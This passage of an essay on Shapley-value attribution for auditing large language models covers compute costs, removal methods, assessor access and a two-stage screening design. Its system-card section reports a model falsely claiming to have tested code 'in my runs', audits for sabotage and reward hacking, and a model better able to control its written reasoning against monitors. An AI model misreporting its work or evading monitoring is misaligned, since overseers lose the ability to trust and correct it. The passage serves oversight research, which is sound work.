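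Sampling error probably explains little of the gap for short prompts. Kang and colleagues allowed at least 16,128 masks for 8 to 11 players and 21,504 for 12 to 36. For up to 14 players, that is more masks than there are coalitions, yet SHAP's R² on the shortest HotpotQA prompts was −1.09. The results from their models with pairwise interactions also suggest this. On the same prompts, those models had an R² of 0.63 when the fit weighted all coalitions equally and −19.14 when it used Shapley weights.

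For the longest reviews, the causes are harder to separate. Random errors in the scores that sum to zero lower R² on average by the sum of their squares divided by 4σ². At the largest budget, a 1,500-word review gets about 29 calls per word. If the earlier formula for a sampling estimator's typical error roughly applies here, noise alone could lower R² by 18 only if outputs varied about 14 times as much over the sampled coalitions as over the test masks. KernelSHAP samples many nearly empty and nearly full reviews, so some difference is likely, but 14 times is a lot. The averages may also make the typical result look worse than it is, since each group has only 20 reviews and R² has no lower limit. For example, one review at −20 and 19 at 0.5 would average −0.5.

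An auditor can check how much comes from the starting value by refitting that one number on the masks already evaluated.

### What stands in for a missing player

The model's output for an "empty" prompt depends on what the auditor substitutes for the missing text. Kang and colleagues replaced missing words with a token for unknown words, so their empty review was a long row of these tokens. The Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's output for that row and its output for the real review.

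Every common way of removing part of the input has a fault. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Fixed substitutes such as padding tokens can also produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Removing single tokens can create false information. *TabSHAP* (2026) removes whole fields instead, because masking the "5" in "Age: 50" would leave an age of 0.

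Researchers disagree about whether mask tokens are a valid substitute for removed words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defends them as a clean way to remove a word's meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts masking only if the model saw masked text during training. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a test on a 0.8-billion-parameter model suggests that the choice of removal method affects the results more than it affects the comparison between attribution methods. Removing the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.584 with mask tokens and by 0.658 with another removal method, and coalition-based methods beat leave-one-out in both cases.

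Realistic replacement words have their own meanings, which can affect the scores of the words being explained. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. When the sampler replaced "plot" and "confusing" to give "practice is fun but brief", the probability of a negative label was 0.51. Restoring "plot" reduced it to 0.03, so "plot" got a contribution of −0.48 in that coalition, even though Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that support the negative label. Averaging over more replacements reduces the influence of each one, but the score still depends on the chosen set of replacements.

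Missing text can also push a model towards a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), and find that it is closely related to how much of the input is missing. Shapley values are more exposed to it than leave-one-out, because half of their weight is on coalitions missing at least half of the other players.

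If the bias depends only on how many sentences are missing, it shifts every Shapley value by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the clinic prompt has a fourth sentence, about parking, and the bias towards "yes" grows to 0.2 when the prompt is empty. Each of the four Shapley values then falls by 0.05. The irrelevant parking sentence gets a value of -0.05, so it appears to count against the answer. A bias that depends on which words are left, as in Lu's example, can also change the ranking.

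Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a small linear adjustment to the model's outputs, preferably a separate one for each percentage of text missing. The adjustment reduced the bias on medical data, including multiple-choice questions answered by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. But they train it to make the model's answer to a masked input match its original answer, so it could also hide real effects of missing evidence.

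Making more model calls doesn't show which replacement to use for removed text. If deletion gives a sentence a score of 0.20 and a mask token gives it 0.15, a larger sample makes both scores more precise but doesn't remove the 0.05 difference. It makes more sense to choose the replacement that fits the question. Deletion is appropriate when an auditor asks what would have happened if a search system hadn't retrieved a document, and substituting a different name is appropriate when the question is whether a person's name affected a decision.

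### Which score answers which question

The best score depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Audit question | Suitable quantity | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| How should several sources share the credit? | Shapley value | Error well below the average share |
| Would the answer survive without this passage? | Leave-one-out | Enough to see whether the answer changes |
| Do two passages repeat or depend on each other? | Interaction | Error well below the interaction |
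| Would different content change the answer? | Causal test with edited text | Enough to see whether the answer changes |
| Which few passages or components are enough? | Test that keeps only those | Correct ranking near the cut-off |

Dividing credit is the clearest use for Shapley values, for example when a company pays the publishers whose articles an answer used. An error of 0.01 is tolerable if five publishers share a total of 1, but too large if 100 do, because the average share is then only 0.01. The parties also have to agree beforehand on what replaces an article when the calculation leaves it out.

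An auditor can test whether an answer needed a particular passage by removing only that passage, and averaging over other coalitions only obscures the result. If the model provides log-probabilities, two calls, one with the passage and one without, give the exact effect. If the auditor has to count sampled answers, 100 responses to each version are enough to estimate a fall in the answer's frequency from 90% to 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A smaller effect needs more responses, but the number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

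An auditor can calculate the interaction between two passages from four values, measured with both present, with each one removed in turn, and with both removed. In the clinic example, sentences A and B give 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, which shows that they are redundant. The same calculation for A and C gives 0 when B is present, because B still supplies the fact about warfarin, and 0.6 when B is removed. The auditor therefore has to decide which other evidence to hold fixed, or average the interaction over many coalitions.

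Causal tests need similar care. To find out whether the model would still postpone the operation if Maria took paracetamol, the auditor has to edit both A and B, because changing only one would test how the model handles a contradiction.

The hardest case is showing that a model did *not* use something, such as an applicant's ethnicity. A leave-one-out score of zero may mean that a postcode supplied the same information, and a Shapley value of zero may mean that positive and negative effects cancelled. An auditor can change the ethnicity in many otherwise identical applications, with and without the postcode, and look at the individual differences as well as their average. If the decision doesn't change in any of 300 independently drawn applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing the ethnicity would alter less than about 1% of decisions on applications of that kind.

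## Which methods audits of the largest models can afford

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested its safety. Recent cards name several methods for examining a model's internals, including gradient attribution. None of the methods described below is a Shapley method, although a developer may have tried one without reporting it.

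### What recent system cards report

Anthropic experimented with sparse-autoencoder features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The assessment looked for problems such as sabotage and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

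*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview model card, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic then used gradient attribution to identify the features that mattered causally. In Shapley terms, the players are the features of a single layer, and a gradient replaces the average over coalitions.

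Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a method that uses a natural language autoencoder to describe in words the model's activation at one token. Unlike Shapley-style attribution, this method doesn't divide credit. An investigator based on Claude used the autoencoder on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

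In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. For those tokens, the autoencoder produced the description "never actually ran it in the session". This suggests that the model represented the claim as false, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt led to the claim. An auditor could investigate that by removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the probability of the false claim changes. Because the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, the auditor would also have to repeat the analysis on the released version.

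Anthropic has continued this kind of work. The Mythos 5.2 card also has a section on the model's internals, as commentator Zvi Mowshowitz shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports behavioural tests and an analysis of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The analysis covers passages in which the model reasons about how it will be graded. Reading a chain of thought takes far less computation than any attribution method, but a model may leave things out of it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than most earlier Claude models, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

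Google has disclosed less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that the Gemini 3 Pro model card gave only a brief overview of its tests and often left out the results.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph traces an answer back through the network's features to the words of the prompt. In the original model, one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active, so a single gradient can mislead. The method removes this dependence for one prompt at a time:

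1. Train a replacement for the feed-forward blocks. It reads the same input as a block and predicts the output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights and the scaling factors of its normalisation layers. Hold these fixed from now on.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the original output and the replacement's prediction. The replacement now reproduces the original model's output on this prompt exactly.
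4. Each feature's input is now a weighted sum of earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Read off the weights with gradients.
5. Draw an edge for each contribution, and delete the weakest edges.

The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

activity of s × ∂(input of t)/∂(activity of s).

Suppose a "postpone" feature in the clinic example receives 1.0 from a feature for warfarin, 0.6 from a feature for the clinic's rule and 0.1 from error terms. These sum to an input of 1.7. Because this input is an additive game, each edge is also the exact Shapley value and the leave-one-out score of its source.

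But the feature activates only if its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.2, removing either the warfarin feature or the rule feature switches it off, because the input falls to 0.7 or 1.1. If the threshold is 0.5, either one is enough to keep it on. The edges are the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from them whether both features are needed or either is enough. To find out, the auditor has to switch off the features in the original model, separately and together.

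The method also leaves two parts of the computation unexplained. Error terms contain whatever the replacement failed to learn, and the graph can't trace them further back. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that a head copied information from the sentence about warfarin, but not why the head attended to that sentence.

Anthropic researchers have used attribution graphs on production models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and later Opus 4.6. In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

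Once the replacement model is trained, a graph takes little computation. With one backward pass per feature, a 1,000-feature graph for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 8 chip-minutes on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training the replacement takes far more computation, and developers may have to repeat it when the original model changes.

### What outside assessors can run

An outside auditor may lack the computing power for a method, or the access it needs. Each kind of access in the table makes further methods possible:

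| Access | What an auditor can run |
|---|---|
| Text responses | Removal tests and Shapley estimates for parts of the prompt, based on sampled answers |
| Log-probabilities | The same methods with fewer calls |
| Reading and changing activations | Patching, and Shapley estimates for heads or layers |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients, learned masks and attribution graphs |
| Training data and saved weights | Influence functions |

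Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading a 100,000-token prompt costs $0.80. At this price, the audit in the earlier example with 100 players costs about $650 if the auditor has exact probabilities, which requires 812 calls, and about $16,000 if the auditor has only the text of the answers, which requires 20,300. If the model also writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning in each call, the cost doubles.

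Scoring all 100,000 tokens for one answer with 13.3 million calls would cost about $10.6 million, and more access to the model wouldn't make those calls affordable. Computing gradients with one backward pass takes only about a minute on a single chip, but an auditor can't do this through an interface that returns only text.

Auditing through a public interface can also change what the Shapley scores measure. Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that can hand a conversation to a less capable model or end it. If only some coalitions of a prompt about computer security trigger a classifier, the coalitions' values come from different models. The scores then describe the behavior of the whole product, which may be what a regulator wants, but not the behavior of Fable itself.

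Developers have begun to give some assessors more access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that participating companies provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. With that access, an assessor can remove a sentence from a prompt and see how both the model's reasoning and its answer change.

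In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. If these include the interpretability tools used for the system cards, METR could use activations and gradients too.

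Publishing the results may be harder. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, including details of a model's architecture. Listing a score for every attention head would reveal how many heads and layers the model has, so METR might have to report scores for larger groups instead. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

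OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

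OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that it doesn't meet the promise. An assessor working on site can therefore compute gradients only if the agreed scope allows it.

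### A two-stage design

An auditor can combine cheap and expensive methods by screening everything first and then estimating Shapley values for what remains. For a 100,000-token prompt with 4,000 sentences, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the answer to explain and the replacement for missing text. Keep the question and basic instructions in every prompt.
2. Score all the sentences with a cheap method, such as ContextCite's regression on 64 reduced prompts.
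3. Make each of the 20 highest-scoring sentences a player. Divide all the other sentences at random into four large blocks, and make each block a player too.
4. Run the model on sampled coalitions of these 24 players, and estimate their Shapley values with a method such as Leverage SHAP or OddSHAP.
5. Remove each player and each pair of players from the full prompt, to see which of them repeat or depend on each other.
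6. Test the fitted model on new masks, with mask sizes drawn uniformly.
7. Repeat the whole procedure, including the screen, with new random choices.

On the model with 50 billion active parameters, at 25 seconds per call, one round takes:

| Step | Calls | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 64 | 0.4 |
| Shapley estimates, 8 × n × log₂(n) calls | 880 | 6.1 |
| All single players and pairs | 301 | 2.1 |
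| Held-out masks | 300 | 2.1 |
| Total | 1,545 | 10.7 |

Five rounds take 54 chip-hours, which cost about $134 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At Fable 5.2's price, the same number of calls would cost about $6,200. Scoring all 4,000 sentences in a single stage with the same formula would take 111 chip-days.

The four large blocks show whether the screen has discarded text that matters. In the clinic prompt, a leave-one-out screen would keep only sentence C. If the auditor then leaves A and B in every prompt, C gets 0.6 and nothing looks wrong. If A and B instead form a block that can be removed, the block gets 0.5 and C gets 0.3. The auditor can then see that the discarded text received most of the credit and needs to be divided further.

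With 24 players, the bound derived earlier limits the error in any score to 2.8 times the root-mean-square prediction error over masks like the held-out ones. If that prediction error is 0.02, every score is within 0.06 of its true value. An auditor could then report that a sentence with a score of 0.30 mattered, but couldn't rank two sentences with scores of 0.06 and 0.05. The 300 masks give only an estimate of the prediction error, and the true error could be larger because of rare combinations they missed.

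Repeating the screen along with the Shapley estimates shows whether the same sentences survive each time, while repeating only the estimates would show just the second stage's sampling error. If a sentence scores 0.3 in three rounds and is grouped into a large block in the other two, the auditor should report that the screen is unstable, not just average the results.

The same design works for internal components, such as the 7,808 attention heads of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Integrated gradients can screen every head in 23 chip-seconds on a 1,000-token prompt. The auditor can then combine the heads into 24 groups and estimate their Shapley values with 880 calls, which take less than 4 chip-minutes. Averaging over 100 prompts takes about 6 chip-hours. Patching the missing heads instead of setting them to zero makes the model less likely to stop working when a coalition leaves out half the heads.

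Researchers have tested most of the parts separately, usually on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Using 64 reduced prompts may not be enough to find the right 20 sentences in a frontier model's prompt, since ContextCite missed some planted instructions even with 500.

### What the screen can lose

Grouping text into blocks can hide some effects even when the discarded text is part of the game. In the simplified "never fails" example, the value is the same whether both words are present or both are absent. If the prompt's important evidence behaves this way and both parts fall into the same block, removing the block doesn't change the value. The block's Shapley value is then zero, and more calls with the same blocks would not reveal the effect.

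Dividing the discarded sentences differently in each round helps because the pair test detects two interacting sentences only when they are in different blocks. With four blocks, two particular sentences fall into the same block about a quarter of the time, so the chance that this happens in all five rounds is about 1 in 1,000. The test can still miss interactions among more than two parts and pairs of opposing effects that are too small to distinguish from noise.

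Using two kinds of screen also reduces the risk. Leave-one-out misses redundant sentences but gives both "never" and "fails" high scores. When there are only a few copies, an additive regression on random masks finds the redundant sentences but gives the two words low scores. Removing each of the 4,000 sentences in turn would take 28 chip-hours, or $3,200 at Fable 5.2's price. An auditor with gradients can estimate the same scores in just over a minute, although the estimate fails where the output has levelled off.

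A random check of the discarded sentences gives only a weak guarantee. If the auditor removes 60 of them one at a time and none has a noticeable effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the discarded sentences have one. But 5% of 3,980 sentences is 199, so the check could easily miss one decisive sentence.

Other losses are permanent because the missing item was never a candidate. A sparse autoencoder can't credit a concept for which it learned no feature. Likewise, if the router doesn't select an expert for the original prompt, that expert's gradient is zero, even if it would take over when another expert is removed. To catch such backups, the auditor has to remove the highest-ranked components and run the screen again.

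### The case for relying on cheaper methods

Auditors have little choice of method when the players are as small as single neurons, because computing power is limited. Estimating Shapley values for all 72 million neurons of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take more computation than training the model did, while a gradient method takes seconds on a short prompt.

Audits also cover many transcripts. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 investigations, most of which contained many conversations. Suppose an auditor wanted to explain one answer from each investigation, with a 100,000-token context and the same 50-billion-parameter model. Running one round of the two-stage design on all these answers would take a total of 5 chip-years and cost about $110,000. Scoring every token instead would take 43,000 chip-years and cost nearly $950 million.

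An audit needs more computation for each model version it covers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version is not enough, partly because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally before release. An auditor who follows a model through 20 snapshots may need 20 explanations of the same behaviour. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which leaves little time for slow methods.

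And many questions, such as whether deleting one instruction would have prevented a harmful action, need only a direct test.

### The case against

The same numbers show that auditors can afford Shapley estimates for a few dozen groups. They could complete all 4,100 explanations on 44 chips in six weeks, the length of Transluce's pilot. They would rarely need that many explanations, because most transcripts contain nothing that needs explaining. Explaining only the 5% that look most worrying would cost about $5,500.

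The methods that take the least computation need gradients or activations, which an outside auditor may not be able to access. The auditor may then have to use sampled Shapley values, even though they take more calls to the model.

The methods that need less computation also miss some evidence, and running them with more computation doesn't fix this. If an audit uses only these methods, its results may look consistent because all of them miss the same redundant evidence. Shapley estimates for a few groups would provide a partial check.

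An inexpensive test could measure how much the methods that use less compute miss on the largest models. With 14 groups of attention heads, exact Shapley values take 16,384 model calls. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about 68 chip-minutes for a 1,000-token prompt, or 114 chip-hours for 100 such prompts. The model's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could compare these values with gradient scores for the same groups, at a cost of about $285.
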